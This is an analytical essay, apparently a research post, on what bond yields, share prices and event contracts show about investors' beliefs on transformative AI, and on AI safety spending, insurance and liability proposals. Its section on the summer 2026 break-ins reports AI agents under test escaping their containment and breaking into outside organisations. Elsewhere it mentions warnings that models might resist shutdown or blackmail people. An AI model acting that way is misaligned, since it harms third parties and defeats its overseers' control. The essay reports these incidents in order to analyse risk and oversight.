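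The 30-year rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026. In a podcast recorded that day, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He attributed the rise since the COVID-19 recession mainly to central banks' efforts to control inflation. AI companies' borrowing probably contributed too, including Meta's sale of about $27 billion in bonds to build data centres. Forces such as ageing populations and demand for safe assets push rates down. According to PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, AI itself could lower real rates for some years by making investors more cautious.

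In the podcast, Halperin made a narrower claim than the original post did. He thinks investors who expected growth of 10% or more would push rates up unmistakably, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

### How much belief could a rate of 2.75% hide?

The 31% rate applies only if investors are certain of a boom. Suppose instead that they see some chance that a dollar will be worthless to them when the government repays the bond, because they will be either dead or enormously rich. If nothing else changes, the bond's price falls by that percentage, and its yearly rate rises by:

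rise in rate = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ years until repayment

| Chance that a dollar becomes worthless before repayment | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 25% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would therefore add at most 1 point to the 30-year rate, and less if a dollar kept some of its value. Monetary policy could easily hide a change of that size. A 56% chance would produce the whole rise from about zero in March 2022 to 2.75% four years later. Investors had other reasons to demand higher rates, so 56% is not an estimate of their beliefs. But a rate of 2.75% doesn't rule out that they see a substantial chance of transformative AI within 30 years.

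The ten-year rate is more informative, because a 50% chance within ten years would add almost 7 percentage points to it. The claim that investors reject the shortest timelines is therefore much better supported than the claim about the next 30 to 50 years.

### Could believers move the rate?

Investors who expect transformative AI affect interest rates only if that expectation changes how they trade or spend. One objection to the argument is that investors can't profit from betting on extinction, because they wouldn't be alive to spend the winnings if they were right.

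Chow and colleagues point out that investors who expect transformative AI can bet on a rise in interest rates. A trader could borrow a 30-year inflation-linked bond, sell it, and buy it back later at a lower price. If the bond makes a single payment at maturity and its rate rises from 2.75% to 5.75%, its price falls by about 58%. The trader can profit as soon as other investors become worried and rates rise, before any catastrophe happens.

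This works only if they become worried before the catastrophe and before she runs out of money. If the rate falls to 1.75% first, the bond gains 34% and she has to explain a large loss to her clients. If the catastrophe comes without warning, she makes no profit.

Chow and colleagues also suggest that people who expect transformative AI could borrow while rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. But few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate, and lenders limit how much each person can borrow.

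Another objection is that too few people think about AI when they decide how much to save. Even someone who fears extinction may keep paying into a pension, because she will need it if the world survives. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence interest rates roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority could move them. They add that rates can reflect coming events that ordinary households ignore, as long as investors in financial markets foresee them.

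The reply about wealth is weak for long-term bonds. If investors with 5% of all wealth decided that a 30-year bond was worthless, and everyone else valued it as before, its price would fall by about 5% and its rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Raising the rate by 2 percentage points would take investors with about 45% of all wealth. The reply about financial markets depends on traders being willing to make the risky bet on rising rates.

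### The sign problem

The simple rule also leaves out disasters that people survive. Fear of these lowers real interest rates, as it does in Barro's rare-disaster model. With γ at 2, the calculation for a 1% yearly chance of each event is:

effect of possible extinction = +1% × 1 = +1.0 point

effect of a possible 40% loss of consumption = −1% × (0.6^−2 − 1) = −1.8 points

After a 40% loss, an extra dollar is worth about 2.8 times as much as usual, so a bond that still pays in full is attractive. Investors who fear both events equally would therefore push the interest rate down by 0.8 points. An observer who used the simple rule would wrongly conclude that they had become less worried about extinction. Even a 0.6% yearly chance of the survivable disaster would offset the effect of a 1% chance of extinction on the rate.

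| Event with a 1% yearly chance | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Loss of 15% of consumption | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Loss of 40% of consumption | −0.7 | −1.8 | −3.6 |

The effect is smaller if the disaster also damages the government's ability to pay. If the bond also lost 40% of its value, the fall with γ at 2 would be 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that survivable disasters may lower rates, but their main argument concerns extinction and very fast growth.

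Uncertainty about growth has a similar effect. Suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4% but also raises its standard deviation from 2% to 15%. If γ is 2, the extra growth raises the rate by 4 percentage points, but the extra uncertainty lowers it by about 4.4.

AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. This competition raises interest rates substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later Maresca paper with the opposite result. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets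 the price of safe bonds may earn less from their work. Chow and colleagues had expected inequality only to dampen the rise in rates, because they thought growth of 30% was impossible without widespread benefits.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as a drug that slows ageing, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to someone much richer. People would then have a reason to save for those goods, so the prospect of growth might not raise rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

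### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in interest rates over a few weeks avoid some of the problems with using their level. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured how American bond yields changed around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, long-term government yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. For bonds of 10 to 30 years, randomly chosen dates produced a change that extreme only 2% to 3% of the time.

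Yields moved in an unusual direction around the releases, but the average size of the movements, ignoring direction, was ordinary. Andrews and Farboodi write that they had expected the reverse. If releases brought important news, some good and some bad, yields should have moved more than usual in both directions.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the July 2026 update of the study, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It sorts the releases by how forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive changed around each one on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The median forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13.

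The next table shows how likely yield changes at least this extreme would be if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. The first test compares the results with those for random dates. The second keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data backwards and forwards in time, which requires leaving out releases after early July 2025.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
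|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All releases, shifted data | 8% | 15% |
| Forecast moved closer, random dates | 1% | 4% |
| Forecast moved closer, shifted data | 3% | 12% |
| Forecast moved further away, random dates | 98% | 74% |

Yields fell mainly around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The evidence for this pattern is good but not overwhelming. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily and the effects of one release are hard to separate from those of the next. Dropping any one date makes little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

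The longer study is a partial replication, since the releases that brought forecasts closer also coincided with falling yields when Andrews and Farboodi looked at 2025 alone. The data end before the AI security incidents of 2026. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) builds on their method and, according to Andrews and Farboodi, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That contrast is hard to explain if investors care only about how fast AI is improving.

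#### What the falls might mean

Under the simple interest-rate rule, a fall in yields means investors expect less growth or a lower chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, the average release lowered investors' expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points.

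These numbers are implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news raised it between releases, investors must have put the chance at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That belief alone would have added about 3 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, which was only 1.6% at the end of that year.

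Andrews and Farboodi also compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose for longer-term bonds, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

Under other explanations, including Maresca's later model, good news about AI can lower yields. In another, by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom enriches people who save much of what they gain, and they put some of those savings into safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) address the same puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, their explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors see its debt as safer and accept less interest. However, the price of insurance against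 an American government default changed little around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

None of these explanations easily accounts for why yields fell after good news about AI but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not really bad news. Forecasts on another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose slightly on average even around those releases.

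The study is therefore better evidence that investors respond to AI news than of what they believe. The fall in yields could reflect less fear of extinction, more fear of a survivable disaster, or greater confidence in the government's finances.

### AI share prices and data centres

Chow and colleagues think AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, although share prices look like a more direct measure. The company that succeeds may not be publicly traded, or a government may take its profits. Faster growth also raises the interest rate investors use to discount future profits.

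Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, its profits grow by 4% a year, and investors want a return of 8%. Its shares are worth:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth) = $10 billion ÷ (8% − 4%) = $250 billion

If growth rises by 2 percentage points throughout the economy, the required return rises by 2γ percentage points. The company's value then rises to $333 billion if γ is 0.5, stays at $250 billion if γ is 1, and falls to $167 billion if γ is 2.

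Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI releases. Investors may have already priced in Nvidia's prospects, or opposing effects may have cancelled each other out.

Share prices may respond to fear of a survivable AI disaster. In a widely read essay in February 2026, Citrini imagined AI replacing so many white-collar workers by 2028 that consumer spending would collapse. American shares fell at about the same time, but a single fall is weak evidence. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said the timing fitted but described the link as alleged.

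#### Why a valuable company can still be dangerous

A high share price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. Suppose an AI company has an 80% chance of being worth $2 trillion and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys $50 trillion of other people's wealth and makes its shares worthless. Ignoring the risk premium, its shares are worth 80% × $2 trillion, or $1.6 trillion. The expected harm to others is $10 trillion, but shareholders can lose only what they invested. The market could price the company correctly even though it does far more harm than good on average.

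Extinction would make every company's shares worthless. The risk therefore gives an investor no reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to an AI company's, so comparing their prices doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. Fear of AI could even make AI shares more expensive. Someone who expects AI to take her job may buy them as insurance, because they should do well if she loses her salary. The economist Andrew Chen has proposed this kind of hedging as a reason AI progress could raise share prices.

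#### What the spending implies

Data centres are expensive, so building them is a stronger sign of confidence than making public statements. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which large technology companies' AI investment, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, but with great uncertainty.

Much of the spending would also make sense without transformative AI. A $100 billion data centre that lasts five years gives its owner a 10% return if it earns about $26 billion a year after running costs. Ten of them would have to earn $264 billion a year, less than 1% of American output. Halperin thinks AI could repeat the boom of the late 1990s, with AI companies' revenue growing fast while economic growth stays far below 30%.

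A company might also build because of a small chance of an enormous return. If a $100 billion investment has a 10% chance of returning $2 trillion and otherwise returns nothing, its average return is $200 billion. Executives could therefore approve the spending while believing that transformative AI will probably not arrive. The spending also reflects the views of a few executives and their lenders more than those of investors in general.

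### Event contracts on AI

An event contract can name AI directly, which a bond can't. But a contract on transformative AI would have a problem that is the reverse of the usual risk premium. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will triple everyone's consumption by the time a contract settles, and that consumption will otherwise stay the same. With γ at 2, a dollar is worth only a ninth as much after the boom, so the contract's price is:

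price = (0.5 × 1/9) ÷ (0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 1) = 10 cents

Anyone who read that price as a probability would think the chance was 10% instead of 50%. Tied-up capital has the opposite effect, pushing the price above the probability. A five-year contract that pays no interest could trade at about 18 cents even if the event were impossible.

Contracts that settle within a few months, such as one on an AI system's test score, would suffer much less from these problems, and traders could quickly learn whether their prices were accurate. But such contracts measure technical progress, so somebody still has to judge what a test score implies for economic growth or human survival.

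Forecasting sites avoid the payment problem because nobody has to buy a contract, but few people answer the questions that matter most here. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast the arrival date of general AI on the Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used, but only 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. That doesn't necessarily conflict with a 30-year real rate of 2.75%, because AI could match people on a test without making the economy grow ten times faster.

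## Is private money preparing for catastrophes caused by AI?

AI developers spend money on making their systems safer, but outsiders can't tell how much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the version Reuters saw in September described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its cost.

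### What developers spend on safety

The best available figure is the share of its AI research computing power that Anthropic uses for safety, which the company published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in one sample week in July 2026. For research that AI carried out itself, it was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. But the company chose the week and did the measuring, and the figures don't show what share of its budget goes to safety.

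Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a quarter to a half of that year's computing went to research, and 6% of the research went to safety, safety computing would cost roughly $1.0 billion to $2.1 billion. The research shares are guesses, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

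Much of this work protects the company as well as the public, so the total would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published it.

| Work | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|
| Screening what AI agents do on its own systems | Protects its code and data | Can stop an agent from attacking outsiders |
| Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen | Reduces the risk of lawsuits and new rules | Protects the possible victims, who would bear most of the harm |
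| Using AI to find flaws in widely used software | Shows customers what the product can do | Protects everyone who uses the software, once somebody fixes it |
| Studying AI's effects on jobs | Helps it prepare for political opposition | Helps governments plan |

In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, so the number doesn't show how many accidents the screening prevented.

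The search for software flaws benefits outsiders more. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that security workers using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws before attackers could exploit them. Someone must then fix each flaw, and unpaid volunteers maintain much of the open-source code the internet depends on.

Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about 0.02% of what it has committed to spend on computing and other purchases.

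### Testing companies, biodefence and charity

Investors have also put money into companies that test AI or defend against its misuse. Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, announced $80 million of funding in 2025. Valthos and Red Queen Bio, which work on defences against engineered pathogens, announced $30 million and $15 million the same year, and OpenAI invested in both. Testing companies can sell to developers every time a new model appears. A biodefence company has fewer regular customers and may depend on governments to buy its products before an attack, a problem vaccine makers also face.

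Charitable money pays for work that has no customers. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 2025 for about $40 million of research on AI safety. Later that year, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for medical research and for protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so if an AI accident made that stake worthless, the foundation would lose most of its money when the public most needed it.

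Adding these sums would not give a reliable total for private spending to prepare for AI catastrophes. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge also covers medicine, the investments are spread over several years, and some money may be counted twice if a research group uses its grant to pay a testing company whose funding is also included.

### What insurers have done

Insurers prepared to stop covering AI risks before the break-ins of summer 2026. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that year. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states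 by the middle of 2026.

That number overstates how much cover has disappeared. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't mean the insurer has done so. The insurer AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Insurers were also reacting mainly to lawsuits over issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, not to the prospect of a catastrophe.

The exclusions could still matter a great deal. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. A business that loses this cover through an exclusion would have to buy a separate AI policy to replace it.

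Insurance policies written for AI are small and can have large gaps. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose. These probably wouldn't cover an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a third party. It also describes policies that exclude systems the buyer can't explain, which would rule out many of today's models.

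The largest developers can buy more, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's cover would pay 0.6% of a $50 billion claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

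Lewin-Smith has an interest in stressing the shortage, but Anthropic's disclosures support his claim. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

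Developers can instead set aside their own money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so victims of a moderately large accident could probably collect. But self-insurance covers nothing beyond the company's own money, and it doesn't require an outsider to examine the company's precautions. A specialist insurer often examines them before accepting the risk, running simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes.

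### A liability system modelled on nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules for AI based on those for American nuclear plants. They would work as follows:

1. The law defines a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the type of failure or the target, such as a power grid.
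2. The developer has to pay for harm to outsiders even if it was careful. Nobody else is liable, so victims don't have to work out whether to sue the developer or its customer.
3. The law caps this liability at a sum well above what the developer could pay by itself.
4. The developer must buy insurance for the capped liability.
5. Insurers pool their money to provide the cover. Because they have few past accidents to study, they inspect developers and model how accidents could happen.

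Compulsory insurance is meant to solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores harm it could never afford to pay for. Trout also thinks it would correct a bias toward the success of companies that underestimate their risks. Suppose two developers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm. One knows this and budgets $1 billion a year for it. The other believes the chance is 0.05%, budgets $100 million and spends the remaining $900 million on growing faster, which makes it more likely to lead the industry. An insurer that charged each company $3 billion a year, three times the expected loss, would remove that advantage.

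The main difficulty is finding the money. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would mostly reduce AI work without making developers more careful. But $200 billion is more than 600 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover in 2025, and a quarter of the roughly $800 billion that American insurers held in 2020 to pay every kind of claim.

Nuclear operators reach their much lower total of about $16.3 billion mainly by promising to contribute after an accident at any plant. Ten AI developers could similarly promise $20 billion each. But an accident might frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry, leaving some developers unable to pay.

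Governments often back nuclear insurance. Under Europe's Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The paper also expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. An AI developer may also replace its main model several times a year, so inspectors may not be able to return to the same system for decades, as they can with a reactor.

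Trout expects insurers to fund safety research as well as inspect. An insurer normally has little reason to pay for such research, because its competitors would benefit too, but a pool with no competitors wouldn't have this problem. The argument is plausible, but nuclear experience only partly supports it, since the fear of being shut down also motivated operators.

#### Charging for disasters nobody can insure

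Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction. For this and other uninsurable risks, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government fee on each large training run, the process that creates a new model. The fee would be:

fee = probability of disaster × damage

A 0.01% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer pays this fee, in effect a tax on risk, before training begins, so it has a reason to be careful even if nobody would survive to sue.

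A government agency would estimate the damage, and a regular survey of independent experts and developers would estimate the probability. Nobody can check answers about extinction, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 15% of the group to say the risk is above 1%, but 30% say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, so they do best by giving it.

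Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee, and making sure most respondents have no financial interest in the result. But the bonus rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If all the experts overlook the same danger, their honest answers can still set the fee far too low.

The government would use some of the money to match what developers give to safety research, with a formula that favours projects with several backers:

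total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula directs public money to research that many developers find useful. But it also gives them an incentive to back one another's projects just to collect the extra money, and a handful of large companies could easily arrange this. Trout recommends fines for collusion and says that both methods need more testing.

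The fee would probably give developers better incentives than the government's old charges for nuclear indemnity. Those charges depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator paid the same no matter how carefully it ran the plant.

### Estimating disasters that nobody has seen

Trout's proposals need a probability for each disaster, but people can't estimate the probability of something they have never imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest combining invented disaster stories with insurers' estimates. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to calculate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through Atlanta. No such attack had ever happened, but the description included the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

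For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story, including who acts, in what order, and where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. The agency could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer. It would then give the story to a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. They would estimate how likely the disaster is and how much it would cost, and update their estimates to account for real incidents. The agency would combine these estimates, publish them with the story, then start on another one.

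The combined estimate adds up each event's yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. The figures in this example are invented.

| Event | Frequency | Cost of each | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of a kind already seen | 2 a year | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid | 1% a year | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Release of an AI-designed pathogen | 0.1% a year | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

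The total is $7 billion a year. An analyst who doesn't use invented stories might count only a quarter of the $6 billion expected from disasters that haven't happened. With the other $1 billion, her total would be $2.5 billion, which is $4.5 billion a year too low. Carpenter and colleagues find that their method's advantage is greatest in the early rounds if other analysts gradually learn to think of the same dangers.

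The advantage depends on the underwriters being right on average, which is doubtful when they have never seen such an event. If the true chance of the pathogen is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the true total is $2.5 billion, the same as the less imaginative analyst's estimate. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates, but in their basic model these errors average out to zero. They also discuss what happens if a frightening story leads underwriters to exaggerate the danger.

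The detail also makes the stories harder to price, because a bomb on one particular corner is much less likely than a bomb somewhere in a city. The agency has to judge how many similar disasters each story represents without counting any twice. The detail may be more useful for prevention than for pricing. If a story shows that a laboratory could have stopped an attack by checking an order for chemicals, the laboratory can introduce that check without knowing the attack's exact probability.

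### The break-ins of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape the networks meant to contain them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, but they were clear near misses for both companies, and the companies' responses show how much they had prepared.

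| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosures | Promised a fifth of its computing power in 2023 to research on controlling advanced AI, then disbanded the team in 2024 after its two leaders left | Published a policy in 2023 that linked stronger safeguards to more capable models |
| August 2026 | Announced a two-week pause in some training | Stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
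| September 2026 | Promised regular reports on unexpected AI behaviour; paused more training after another agent got around its controls | Published its measurements of computing and oversight; planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company |

Both companies had safety policies and isolated test environments before July, but the environments failed. The pauses and promises of outside scrutiny came afterwards. Anthropic's published screening figures are for August, so they don't show whether the same controls were running in April. This timeline may be unfair to the companies, because nobody hears about break-ins that earlier precautions prevented.

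The pauses were real sacrifices in a competitive industry and no law required them, but they were short. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government rules and an industry-wide slowdown, which President Trump rejected.

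#### Investors and insurers afterwards

Investors still offered the companies more money after the break-ins. In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the valuation OpenAI first wanted at $1.5 trillion. By 6 November, OpenAI had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The total reportedly reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

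OpenAI therefore raised less than it wanted, but at a valuation 47% higher than in March. Hindustan Times attributes investors' cooler mood to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. It doesn't mention the break-ins. Investors seem to have worried more that politicians would slow the industry than that its systems would cause an accident. But the break-ins may have made political restrictions more likely, so the two fears are hard to separate.

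Investors also bought Anthropic's shares despite warnings in its filing that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people, which CBS News describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in early October. The shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at just over $97, or 17% above the sale price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. However, high valuations don't show that investors thought AI was safe.

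Insurers were more cautious. By October, Verisk was considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents. The broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers, calling AI exclusions a "backward step" and saying it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh negotiates for businesses that buy insurance, so it has good reason to object. Some people in the industry called for the government to cover the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.

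### Do developers have enough reason to be careful?

Developers have a lot to lose from an accident. Anthropic's shareholders own a company worth more than $1 trillion, and many employees can't sell most of their shares for months. A serious accident could drive away Anthropic's customers and lead governments to restrict its products. The company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so impatient shareholders can't force them to release a model early. After the company's IPO, CEO Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

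These incentives are strong, but too weak for the largest disasters. Suppose an accident would destroy a developer worth $1.5 trillion and do $10 trillion of harm to other people. The developer could reduce the risk by delaying a new model for further tests, at a cost of $15 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The delay is worthwhile for the developer if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 1 percentage point, whereas a reduction of 0.15 points is enough to make it worthwhile for the public.

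Competition widens the gap because customers may switch to a rival during the delay. If the developer permanently loses 5% of its value as a result, the delay costs it another $75 billion.

| Situation | Fall in risk needed for the developer to gain | Fall in risk needed for the public to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals also wait | 1 point | 0.15 points |
| Rivals release their models and take customers | 6 points | 0.15 points |

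The public's figure doesn't change, because the $75 billion only moves to a rival company. But the public gains less from the delay if the rival's model is just as dangerous.

Anthropic's plans suggest that competition matters this much. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will let in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also takes Anthropic to be claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires. The pauses of August and September show that developers will accept some disadvantages alone, but those pauses lasted weeks and followed public embarrassment.

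A rule that applied to every developer would keep careful companies from losing customers to less careful rivals, but a company would still lose less than the public in a disaster. The industry has so far agreed only to voluntary controls. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce them by refusing to cover executives who ignored a safety problem reported inside their company. Executives would then risk their own money, a more immediate threat than a share of a $10 trillion disaster. This would work only if employees reported the problem and the insurer found out.
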